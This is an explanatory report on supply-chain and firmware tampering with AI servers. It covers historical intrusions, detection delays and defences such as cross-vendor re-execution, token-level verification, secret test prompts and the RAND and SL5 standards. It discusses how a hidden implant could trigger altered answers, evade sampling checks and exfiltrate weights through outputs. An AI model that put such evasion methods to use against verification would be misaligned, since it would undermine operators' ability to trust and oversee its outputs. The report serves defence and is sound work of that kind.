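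An attack in 2026 came closer to affecting the integrity of an AI company's products. On 31 March, attackers took over the account of a developer who maintains Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that mainly seeks money. OpenAI then disclosed that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had run one of the malicious versions. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or taken user data, but it replaced the signing certificate as a precaution. The attack didn't specifically target OpenAI or involve firmware or model weights.

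### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Governments also suspect each other of tampering with AI chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In this dispute, a backdoor means a hidden way to track, control or shut down a chip remotely, not a way to change a model's answers.

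The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in a kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

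Without evidence, there is little reason to believe the H20 has a backdoor. The accusation may have had a commercial purpose, since it came about two weeks after NVIDIA announced that it would resume H20 sales to China, when Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But NVIDIA's denial is hard to check from outside because the company has published little about the chips' control processors. China's worry about American hardware is much like Western buyers' worry about parts made in China.

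Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Some of the trackers were inside the servers. A tracker doesn't change what a server computes, but someone who can hide one in a server before delivery could also install an implant.

The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed China had sought information through access to NVIDIA's leadership, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Both China and the company denied this. The reports concern espionage and chip exports, not altered hardware. NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation in November and said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets had been compromised.

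### No confirmed attack on a model through hardware

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a state, or anyone else, tampered with a production AI model through its hardware or firmware. In the publicly known cases, researchers altered their own models to test attacks they had developed. The closest precedents outside AI are the NSA's implants in servers on their way to customers and Stuxnet, which made machines misbehave while their operators saw normal readings. An attack on a deployed model would have to combine the NSA's method of compromising hardware with Stuxnet's hidden sabotage.

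## How often supply-chain intrusions go undetected

Nobody knows what share of supply-chain intrusions go undetected. Investigators who find 50 intrusions in a year can't tell from that number whether there were 60 in total or 600. They can find out how long the known intrusions lasted and who noticed them, which at least indicates how hard those intrusions were to find.

### How long known intrusions lasted

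Most figures on dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to discovery, come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases. Outsiders, such as government agencies or security companies, told 34% of victims, and the attackers told the other 14%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives medians of nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them.

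Dwell times used to be much longer. The figures below come from an early edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends*, Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*, *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024), *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025), and the 2026 report. The last column includes victims who learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

| Year | Median dwell time | Victims who first learned of the intrusion from someone else |
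|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 94% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 41% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 48% |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) reports that the median had dropped to 101 days by 2017. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves has improved much less steadily, and it was higher in 2020 than in any later year in the table.

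Ransomware explains part of the fall in dwell time, because attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment for unlocking a victim's files. Dark Reading reported that in 2021 Mandiant's ransomware cases lasted about five days and its other cases 36 days, while the overall median was 21.

The effect was probably smaller in 2025, when ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's cases. Even if all of those were shorter than the median, excluding them would only move the median to the current 57th percentile. The attacker's aim matters more. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days, as did cases in which North Koreans used false identities to get remote IT jobs.

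The median can also fall because attackers have become better at hiding. Suppose investigators find five intrusions after 5, 10, 15, 200 and 400 days, for a median of 15. If the two longest intrusions had stayed hidden, the median would be 10. Conversely, finding more old intrusions pushes the median up. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers, but better searching could produce the same rise without any increase in such cases.

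### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025) reported that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware had stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. Mandiant repeated the figure in its 2026 report. The 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage.

The intruders, whom Google suspects of links to China, targeted American law firms, software providers and technology companies. They put BRICKSTORM on firewalls and other network appliances, which usually can't run security software. From there they used stolen passwords to reach the servers that manage an organisation's virtual machines.

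Investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in, because the logs had expired. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion on day 393 has no record of the first 303 days. In several cases the intruders had also deleted BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. After one organisation had begun investigating, the intruders installed a new copy set to stay silent until a date months later.

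Mandiant released a tool for finding the malware. Its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that many organisations would use it and discover current or past intrusions, according to CyberScoop.

In February 2026, Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues reported in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* that a group with similarities to the first had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a Dell data-recovery product since at least mid-2024. In September 2025 the group began replacing BRICKSTORM with a newer program. Ukhanov and colleagues could not tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to investigations.

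The Hacker News (2026) described another case, investigated by the security firm Volexity, in which intruders went undetected for at least 18 months. They had also compromised the company that managed the victim's IT, and Volexity believes they entered through that company. The first clue was a storage appliance that contacted an attacker-controlled domain instead of its maker's cloud service, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. After the victim cleaned its systems, the intruders used stolen administrator passwords to return.

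### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The intruders who compromised Orion had entered SolarWinds' systems by September 2019, according to the company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. The US government says the intruders worked for Russian intelligence, which Russia denies.

The attackers first tested whether they could get harmless code into an official release, and from 20 February 2020 they inserted a backdoor. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* explains that they swapped one file for another while SolarWinds' computers were compiling the source code. Developers who reviewed the source saw nothing wrong, and the finished update carried SolarWinds' genuine signature.

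As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoored SolarWinds Orion update between March and June 2020. SolarWinds' chief executive estimated that the intruders then compromised about 100 companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, and about a dozen government agencies. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before activating and disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, so later inspections of the build process would not have found it.

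Several organisations noticed part of the SolarWinds attack without understanding it. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that the US Justice Department saw unusual traffic from Orion in late May. In July, Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what might have been a bad SolarWinds update. It removed the intruders but thought it had too little evidence to report. About three months later, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It and SolarWinds investigated but could not identify the cause, and they closed the case.

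FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, uncovered the attack. A member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on his account, called him, and learned that he had not registered the second one. FireEye spent several weeks tracing the intrusion to Orion, and SolarWinds learned of it on 12 December, almost ten months after the first backdoored build.

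FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack because the intruders tried to log in as one of its employees, not because it noticed a problem with the software update. The intruders needed the login to steal from the company. Attackers who only wanted to change a model's answers might have less reason to move around a network in ways that could expose them.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who led the analysis of the backdoor, said the attackers could have adapted their tool to many other software products. He thought other companies might have suffered the same attack without knowing it.

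### XZ Utils

On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, warned a security mailing list that someone had put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. He found it after noticing that logins through SSH, the usual way to administer a Linux machine remotely, were using too much processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was producing unexpected warnings (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

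Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, so a reviewer who read only the project's public repository would have missed that part. The person who added the backdoor had done useful work on XZ Utils for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. Freund thought someone might have broken into this person's computer, but considered that less likely because the person had also discussed supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists.

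Freund found the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Version 5.6.0 was only five weeks old and had reached mostly test versions of Linux. A few months later, the backdoor would probably have been on many servers.

The attacker made a mistake that slowed logins, and Freund could investigate because the code was public. An engineer who noticed something similar in a BMC would have to reverse-engineer its compiled firmware, and might not think a slow BMC worth investigating.

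### Delays in other known cases

Other well-known supply-chain and firmware cases took anything from weeks to years to discover.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Delay | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper firewalls | 2012 | December 2015 | More than 3 years | Juniper, during a code review |
| M.E.Doc accounting software | April 2017 | June 2017 | About 10 weeks | Victims, when the attackers destroyed their data |
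| CCleaner, a PC maintenance program | August 2017 | September 2017 | 4 weeks | Outside security companies |
| ShadowHammer (ASUS updates) | June 2018 | January 2019 | About 7 months | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds | February 2020 | December 2020 | Almost 10 months | FireEye, a customer |
| Codecov, a software-testing tool | January 2021 | April 2021 | 2 months | A customer |
| XZ Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | 5 weeks | Freund, a user |
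| BRICKSTORM, through an IT provider | By March 2024 | September 2025 | At least 18 months | Volexity, hired to investigate |
| iLOBleed (BMC implant) | Unknown | Reported 2021 | Unknown | Amnpardaz |
| MoonBounce (UEFI implant) | Unknown | Late 2021 | Unknown | Kaspersky |

These are famous cases, so their average would be a poor guide to supply-chain attacks in general. But Juniper is the only supplier in the table that found the problem itself. Most of the other compromises were discovered because a customer, a user or an outside company noticed something odd.

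The Juniper case is the closest to a compromise of server firmware. Someone changed the operating system of the company's firewalls so that an eavesdropper could decrypt private traffic, and Juniper distributed the change in official releases for more than three years. The Codecov case is more encouraging because a customer discovered the tampering by comparing the hash of a downloaded script with the published one. The same check would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the malicious code was in the official file.

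### Malicious software packages

Software packages provide larger samples. Programmers download ready-made code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and attackers upload malicious packages there. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Marc Ohm and colleagues examined 174 malicious packages used in real attacks and found that they were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them.

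Package registries and security companies now scan new uploads automatically and often catch an attack on a popular package within hours. In September 2025, attackers took over a developer's account and altered widely used npm packages, including chalk and debug. The malicious versions remained available for about two hours.

Searching a whole registry can also show how many malicious packages defenders had missed. In a 2021 study, Ruian Duan and colleagues scanned more than a million packages and found 339 malicious ones that nobody had reported. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of them.

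Applying these lifetimes to firmware would be risky. Anyone can download every package in a public registry, read its code and see when it appeared. Firmware is usually compiled, sometimes encrypted, and different for each server model, and an implant may exist on only one machine. Many malicious packages are also crude, written by criminals who want as many victims as possible. A state's firmware implant would probably last longer than a typical package, but the package studies can't show how much longer.

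### Estimating the cases nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals they can't see. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second batch and use the share of marked fish in it to estimate the total.

The same reasoning could apply to intrusions. Suppose two security teams search the same organisations independently. The first finds 40 intrusions and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all intrusions, its own 30 imply a total of 100:

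estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different intrusions, so neither team found the other 42.

This assumes that every intrusion is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that some are easy and most are stealthy.

| | True number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Stealthy | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
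| Total | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams would report the same 40, 30 and 12, and estimate the same total of 100. But the true total is 180, and they have missed 122. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mainly of easy cases, which makes both teams look better at searching than they are. If there were another 500 implants in firmware that neither team inspected, the results would be the same.

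Other errors can make the estimate too high. Security companies mostly have different customers, so they may have few cases in common even if each finds nearly everything it looks for. They also use different names for the same attackers. Volexity's VerdantBamboo overlaps with groups that Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike call UNC5221, Clay Typhoon and Warp Panda. If the two teams failed to recognise that two of their 12 shared cases were shared, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

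There seems to be no published estimate of how often supply-chain or firmware intrusions go undetected. To produce one, companies would have to share confidential case lists, and there are probably too few known firmware cases for a useful result.

A more practical approach is to plant harmless changes and count how many a team finds. The chip inspectors who found 37 of 40 alterations were tested this way. An AI company could plant changes in its servers' firmware to measure how well its searches work, at least against the kinds of change its testers thought of.

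### Why firmware intrusions are harder to find

The BRICKSTORM cases probably give the best available indication of how long an implant in a BMC or DPU could last, since those devices, like the appliances in the BRICKSTORM cases, rarely run security software. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that appliances also have little storage, so investigators may struggle to confirm that an intruder was ever there.

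An implant in a BMC could be even harder to investigate. Many companies back up the disks of their virtual machines, and some victims found BRICKSTORM in those backups after the intruders had removed it. Far fewer companies probably keep old copies of the firmware in their servers' flash chips, so an attacker who restored the original firmware after changing a model's answers might leave no evidence.

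Evidence in memory disappears even sooner. According to a passage from Volexity's account of SolarWinds, quoted in a comment on Schneier's page, the victim had restarted the affected machines several times before the investigators arrived, erasing much of what was in memory. Engineers who mistook tampering for a faulty chip would also restart the server, and maintenance records could list some of these cases as hardware faults.

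It is hard to know how many organisations inspect their firmware. Microsoft commissioned a survey of 1,000 companies in 2021, and more than 80% said they had experienced at least one firmware attack in the previous two years. That is hard to reconcile with the handful of implants researchers have documented, and respondents may have counted attempted attacks or ordinary malware. Microsoft published the survey while promoting PCs with extra firmware protection.

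An attack's reach also affects its chance of discovery. Suppose each affected organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing. If n organisations are affected, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.999^n.

If each affected organisation had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering an intrusion, discovery would be almost certain with 18,000 victims but only about 10% likely with 100. The real odds vary widely between victims, but the effect of victim numbers helps explain why the well-known supply-chain cases are mostly attacks on widely used products. An implant in the servers of one AI company would have few chances to be noticed, although a good security team would have better than 1 in 1,000 odds of finding it.

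### Whether few discoveries mean few attacks

Banerjee warns of survivorship bias in the record of state sabotage, because nobody hears about the most successful operations. This is a good reason not to treat the known cases as the total, but it doesn't prove that hidden cases exist, since the public record would look the same if there were none.

There may be few firmware attacks to find. Intruders using BRICKSTORM malware stayed hidden for more than a year by editing ordinary start-up scripts on appliances, without touching the firmware beneath the operating system. An attacker who can do that has little reason to build a firmware implant, which costs more to develop and could ruin the operation by crashing the machine. Mandiant also concludes that most successful intrusions in 2025 resulted from basic human and organisational failures. This argument is strongest for theft and espionage.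 Firmware is more useful to an attacker who wants to change a model's answers without leaving a trace in its files.

Some firmware searches have also been extensive. Kaspersky has included a UEFI scanner in its products since 2019 but has publicly reported only a few implants. If such implants were common on the computers it protects, Kaspersky would probably have found more. The scanner gives little information about BMCs, DPUs or AI servers.

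How strongly the lack of public cases counts as evidence against attacks depends on how likely an attack is to be discovered and published. Suppose that attackers had tampered with AI server firmware on 20 separate occasions. If each attack had a 50% chance of discovery and publication, the chance of hearing about none of them would be less than one in a million, so the lack of public cases would be strong evidence against 20 attacks. If each had only a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be 36%, and the lack of cases would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured the real figure for AI servers, but the cases above suggest that it is closer to 5% than to 50% for a careful attack on one company.

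## Defences that do not rely on one machine's word

A compromised server can falsify its own checks, and remote attestation still requires trusting the chip that signs the report and its manufacturer. Other defences depend on something outside the server, such as an honest supplier, a separate network or a second computer of a different make. These also require trust, and they differ mainly in what must be trusted.

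### Controlling what arrives

Careful buying depends on the buyer recognising a trustworthy supplier and on nobody having compromised that supplier. Juniper, ASUS and SolarWinds were all reputable when they were compromised, so any sensible list of approved suppliers would have included them. Vetting is more useful for excluding companies that a hostile government controls. A large buyer can also insist on a contract that requires the supplier to report breaches and to impose the same duty on its own suppliers.

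With an inventory of components and firmware versions, an operator can identify which machines need attention when a flaw becomes public, although the inventory won't reveal an implant. The usual format is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. After the EDK II announcement, an operator with an accurate inventory could have listed the affected servers at once, while others had to wait for each server maker to say which models were vulnerable.

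When the servers arrive, the buyer can X-ray some of them, compare their boards with a known good one and read their flash chips with external equipment. Sampling works well against tampering that affects many machines. If 60 servers in a delivery of 1,000 have an implant, an inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one server has an implant, the chance is 5%, and the inspector still has to recognise the implant.

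Numbered seals, with photographs sent separately, make it harder to open a box in transit without the buyer noticing. This works only if the interceptor can't copy the seals, and an agency like the NSA, whose staff repackaged the equipment they had altered, may be able to. A buyer can also choose boxes at random from a distributor's general stock, so that nobody knows which ones to intercept. Neither measure helps if the tampering happened at the factory.

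Reproducible builds help detect tampering with the vendor's own software. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then build the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the vendor's. This would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which the attackers inserted during compilation.

The comparison assumes that someone has reviewed the source properly and that the builders don't all use the same corrupt compiler. The first is a big assumption, since the EDK II flaw was in public code for 18 years. Outsiders also need the source to make the comparison, but most server firmware is proprietary. OpenBMC, an open-source project for BMC firmware, and Caliptra are exceptions.

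### Limiting what an implant can do

If an implant gets in anyway, the operator can limit what it can reach. An isolated management network keeps most outsiders away from the BMCs, but an intruder on one server may be able to reach that network through the server's BMC. The network therefore also has to block traffic between BMCs.

The IOMMU can stop a malicious network card or DPU from writing to memory it does not need to access, but only if the operator leaves it on and gives up the fastest transfers into GPU memory. An operator could accept slower transfers on just the servers that handle the most sensitive work.

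Blocking outbound connections stops an implant from contacting its operator or downloading more code, which the SolarWinds backdoor needed to do. It is less effective against an implant that alters a model's answers, because that implant can contain all its instructions from the start, receive its trigger in an ordinary prompt and deliver the result as an ordinary reply.

Limits on outbound data can still help indirectly, because an attacker usually needs a copy of the weights to plan a precise change. The attacker might steal them by hiding small pieces in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate server with its own isolated hardware and software. The researchers estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

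### Restoring firmware from outside

Under NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, a device should protect its firmware by accepting only authenticated updates, detect unauthorised changes to firmware and critical settings, and recover by restoring a good copy. NIST calls a device that does only the first "protected", one that does only the other two "recoverable", and one that does all three "resilient".

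Firmware recovery assumes that neither the device component that performs it nor the stored copy has been compromised. If an intruder altered the firmware before the vendor signed it, recovery will reinstall the implant.

A technician can avoid relying on the device by connecting a programmer directly to its flash chip and writing a known-good image. Neither the BMC nor the main processor takes part, so an implant like iLOBleed can't interfere. Reading the chip first also gives investigators a copy of its previous contents.

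Rewriting firmware with an external programmer is slow. At half an hour per server, a cluster of 2,000 servers would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months, and each server has several chips to rewrite. Some firmware is stored inside other chips, where the programmer can't reach it. External rewriting therefore makes more sense for suspect machines, or for rented machines between tenants, than as a monthly routine.

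### Running the same request on different hardware

None of these measures checks the answers that users receive. Independent re-execution does. The operator keeps a record of requests and answers, picks a random share of them, runs those requests again on hardware from another supplier and compares the results. If the operator re-runs a share s of requests and an implant has altered k answers, the chance of re-running at least one altered answer is

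1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Altered answers (k) | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 94% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Re-running 1% of requests would very likely expose an implant that altered 300 answers, but would probably miss one that altered ten. An attacker who wants to mislead one ministry on one subject might need to alter only a few answers, so this check can miss an implant that is rarely triggered.

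Re-running an altered answer exposes it only if the comparison recognises the alteration. If each answer is re-run with probability s and the comparison recognises an altered answer with probability d, the chance of detecting at least one of k altered answers is 1 − (1 − sd)^k. With s = 1% and k = 300, that chance is 95% if the comparison recognises every altered answer it checks, but 78% if it recognises only half of them.

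The operator should choose which requests to re-run only after the server has answered them, because a compromised server that knew the selection in advance could answer those requests correctly. A device outside the server needs to record the answers, since the server could otherwise send users one answer and log another.

If re-executing a computation on a second machine gives a different result, the operator needs a third machine to determine which result is wrong. Re-execution also won't reveal whether someone poisoned the model during training.

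### Harmless differences between chips

Uncompromised machines also produce slightly different results, because chips that add the same numbers in different orders round them differently. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. For Jais, a model with eight billion weights, fewer than one in ten of the scores that determine the next token matched bit for bit. They found that one cause was the chips' built-in matrix multiplication instructions, which ordinary software settings don't control.

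The text differed much less than the scores. Jais's answers averaged only 12.5 tokens, and 93.5% of them were the same on both chips. A second model, OLMoE, always wrote 1,024 tokens, and only about a third of its answers were the same on both. An operator who checked for tampering by comparing the text would therefore raise a false alarm on about two-thirds of OLMoE's untampered answers.

More precise arithmetic is only a partial solution. It reduced the error in Jais's scores by 43% but took about three times as long. A faster version kept 94% of that reduction at 1.3 times the original running time. In both versions, the share of identical answers hardly changed.

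*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the two machines' choices token by token rather than comparing whole texts. The first machine records the random seed it used to choose its tokens. The second machine takes the finished answer, applies the same seed and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. Where the two differ, it measures how much higher its own choice scored. A rounding difference should produce only a small gap, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

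After about 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect that someone had compressed a model's weights to four bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest answers came from two types of GPU. In that case, the method failed to distinguish a slight increase in randomness from ordinary variation for one model. All the GPUs tested were NVIDIA's, and Fuadi and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons between suppliers may be noisier.

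A triggered backdoor also differs from the changes in these tests, which affected every answer or a steady share of tokens. Suppose a compromised server begins its advice on chest pain with "stay at home". Those words would differ sharply from the honest machine's predictions, but most of the remaining text might match them, because it follows naturally from that opening. Averaging over the whole answer could hide the difference. A score that emphasises a few large differences should work better, and Karvonen and colleagues found that such scores improved detection of rare sampling bugs.

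### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Another approach is to eliminate the unexplained differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that NVIDIA GPUs give identical results if the model, hardware type, software versions and number of requests processed together stay the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, in which the order of additions depends on timing. Most of the conditions that must stay the same rarely change, so the operator has to record only one extra number for each step of the calculation.

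Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted every bit of the results for a model with four billion weights. With a tool like this, the checking machine needs no accelerator, and an attacker can't hide a change within the tolerance for rounding. Emulating a large model this way would presumably be slow, so it may suit disputed answers better than routine checks.

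*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. This gives up some of the tuning that makes each GPU fast. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for earlier software that made results independent of how many requests a GPU processed together.

### Components that suppliers share

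Re-execution works only if an attacker hasn't compromised both machines in the same way. Buying from two suppliers makes this less likely, but their products may share manufacturers and firmware. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main accelerators of both NVIDIA and AMD. Servers built around either may have BMC firmware from AMI, UEFI firmware based on EDK II and memory from the same factory.

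A compromised component shared by two machines defeats a comparison of their outputs only if it makes both give the same wrong answer. A hardware Trojan would have difficulty doing this, because the two accelerators have different circuits. An implant in shared BMC firmware could do it more easily by rewriting the system prompt, since the same words would have much the same effect on both machines. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a checking machine with different firmware and running it on a separate network.

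Some developers already have the hardware to check results from one supplier's chips against another's. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. A company that uses only NVIDIA chips would have to adapt its software to another supplier's, which could cost more than the checks.

### Secret test prompts

An operator can also send a server questions with known answers, through the same route as ordinary users' requests. If these tests are indistinguishable from ordinary requests, an implant can't tamper with ordinary requests while leaving the tests alone. The operator can focus the questions on subjects that an attacker would probably target, such as medical emergencies or a military crisis, which random re-execution might rarely include.

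The test questions have to change, because a compromised server sees every prompt and could learn to recognise repeated ones. Even fresh questions are unlikely to include a deliberately obscure trigger. Re-execution has an advantage because it uses real traffic, which contains the trigger whenever the attack takes place.

### The cost of checking answers

Reading a finished answer takes less computing than writing one, because an accelerator can process all its tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times. Checking 1% of answers would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computing, and checking 25% would add 5% to 8%. False alarms may be a greater burden. A service that checked 10,000 answers a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would have 100 false alarms to investigate each day.

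A protected processor can also check the GPU's work as it happens. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes such a check for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The processor accepts rounding errors up to twice the largest seen in clean tests. This approach depends on the processor's protection, which TEE.fail and similar attacks have put in doubt.

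Cryptographic proofs need the least trust. The server produces a proof that it ran the approved model correctly, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the server. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that generating the proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the model's layers. In one recorded run with Llama-2-70B, one inference took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent producing the proof and the record of calculations behind it. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor that didn't have the weights. Producing the proof is still far too slow for a chatbot, though the delay might be acceptable for an occasional, very important decision.

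### What the security standards demand

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, one for each of its five categories of attacker. The levels are the best-known security benchmark for AI companies, and each one includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of hardware and supplier measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a built-in root of trust |
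| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Reputable hardware sources; monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Source-code audits for all hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware only from in-house or highly trusted sources; frequent inspection for drill holes and replaced cables |

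RAND wrote the levels to prevent theft, so some measures do little for integrity. For example, limiting how much data can leave the building won't stop an implant from changing an answer. Other measures serve both purposes. At SL3, the company keeps a protected reference copy of its security-critical software and frequently compares the running copies with it, which RAND notes could also protect the integrity of the wider system.

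The upper levels could not be met when RAND published them. RAND described network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap" in the code audits that SL4 requires, and judged SL5 impossible at the time. SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

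*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed requirements for the top level, SL5, covering integrity as well as theft. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

The draft requires companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, use several where possible and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, companies must test a sample to confirm that the chips block access from the host, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware. They must also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

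The draft also includes measures to limit the damage from a compromised host. The accelerator itself must control access to its memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override the restriction. The most sensitive models run on a network with no outside connections. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or implant in one doesn't expose the traffic.

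Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that suitable accelerators may not be available in time. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the main processor's protection. They also warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other control. In response, they mainly propose requiring chip makers to use anti-tamper technology throughout development, but buyers would find this hard to verify.

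Another weakness is that most of the supply-chain controls refer companies to general NIST guidance and give few details of their own. The firmware requirements also concentrate on accelerators and leave other components, which would include BMCs, to existing frameworks. And a company can use a network with no outside connections to train models and serve its own staff, but not to run a public chatbot.

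### Policy proposals

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't invest enough in integrity without government help, and make four recommendations to the United States. Intelligence agencies should test AI companies' infrastructure by attacking it, while private security firms try to poison leading models. NIST should write voluntary security frameworks covering the whole life of an AI system. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats. Government research agencies should recruit three programme managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems that may be compromised.

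The test attacks would give the most direct evidence about firmware, if the attackers were allowed to tamper with servers as well as networks. A shared centre could help by pooling findings, since a company that finds one strange BMC has little to compare it with.

IFP, an American think tank, has published a more ambitious proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. It covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft, and lists hardware security among the main needs.

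### US and EU rules

Few current rules address tampering with AI servers directly. US federal rules mostly concern what the government buys. From December 2027, agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from three named Chinese makers, but the ban doesn't require anyone to inspect other suppliers' products. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement for agencies to collect a standard security declaration from software suppliers, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

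CISA and foreign partners have updated their minimum contents for software bills of materials (SBOMs), replacing a US list from 2021, according to it-daily's *CISA and Global Partners Update SBOM Guidelines* (2026). CISA and its G7 partners have also published a list for AI systems, which adds models and datasets. The AI list isn't mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

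A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification as well as theft, but lets them choose the measures.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It also requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs, though that duty does not yet apply. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, and a final version could make these duties more concrete.

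The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with firmware. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. This should leave fewer servers with known flaws that nobody will fix, but it won't make operators install the updates.

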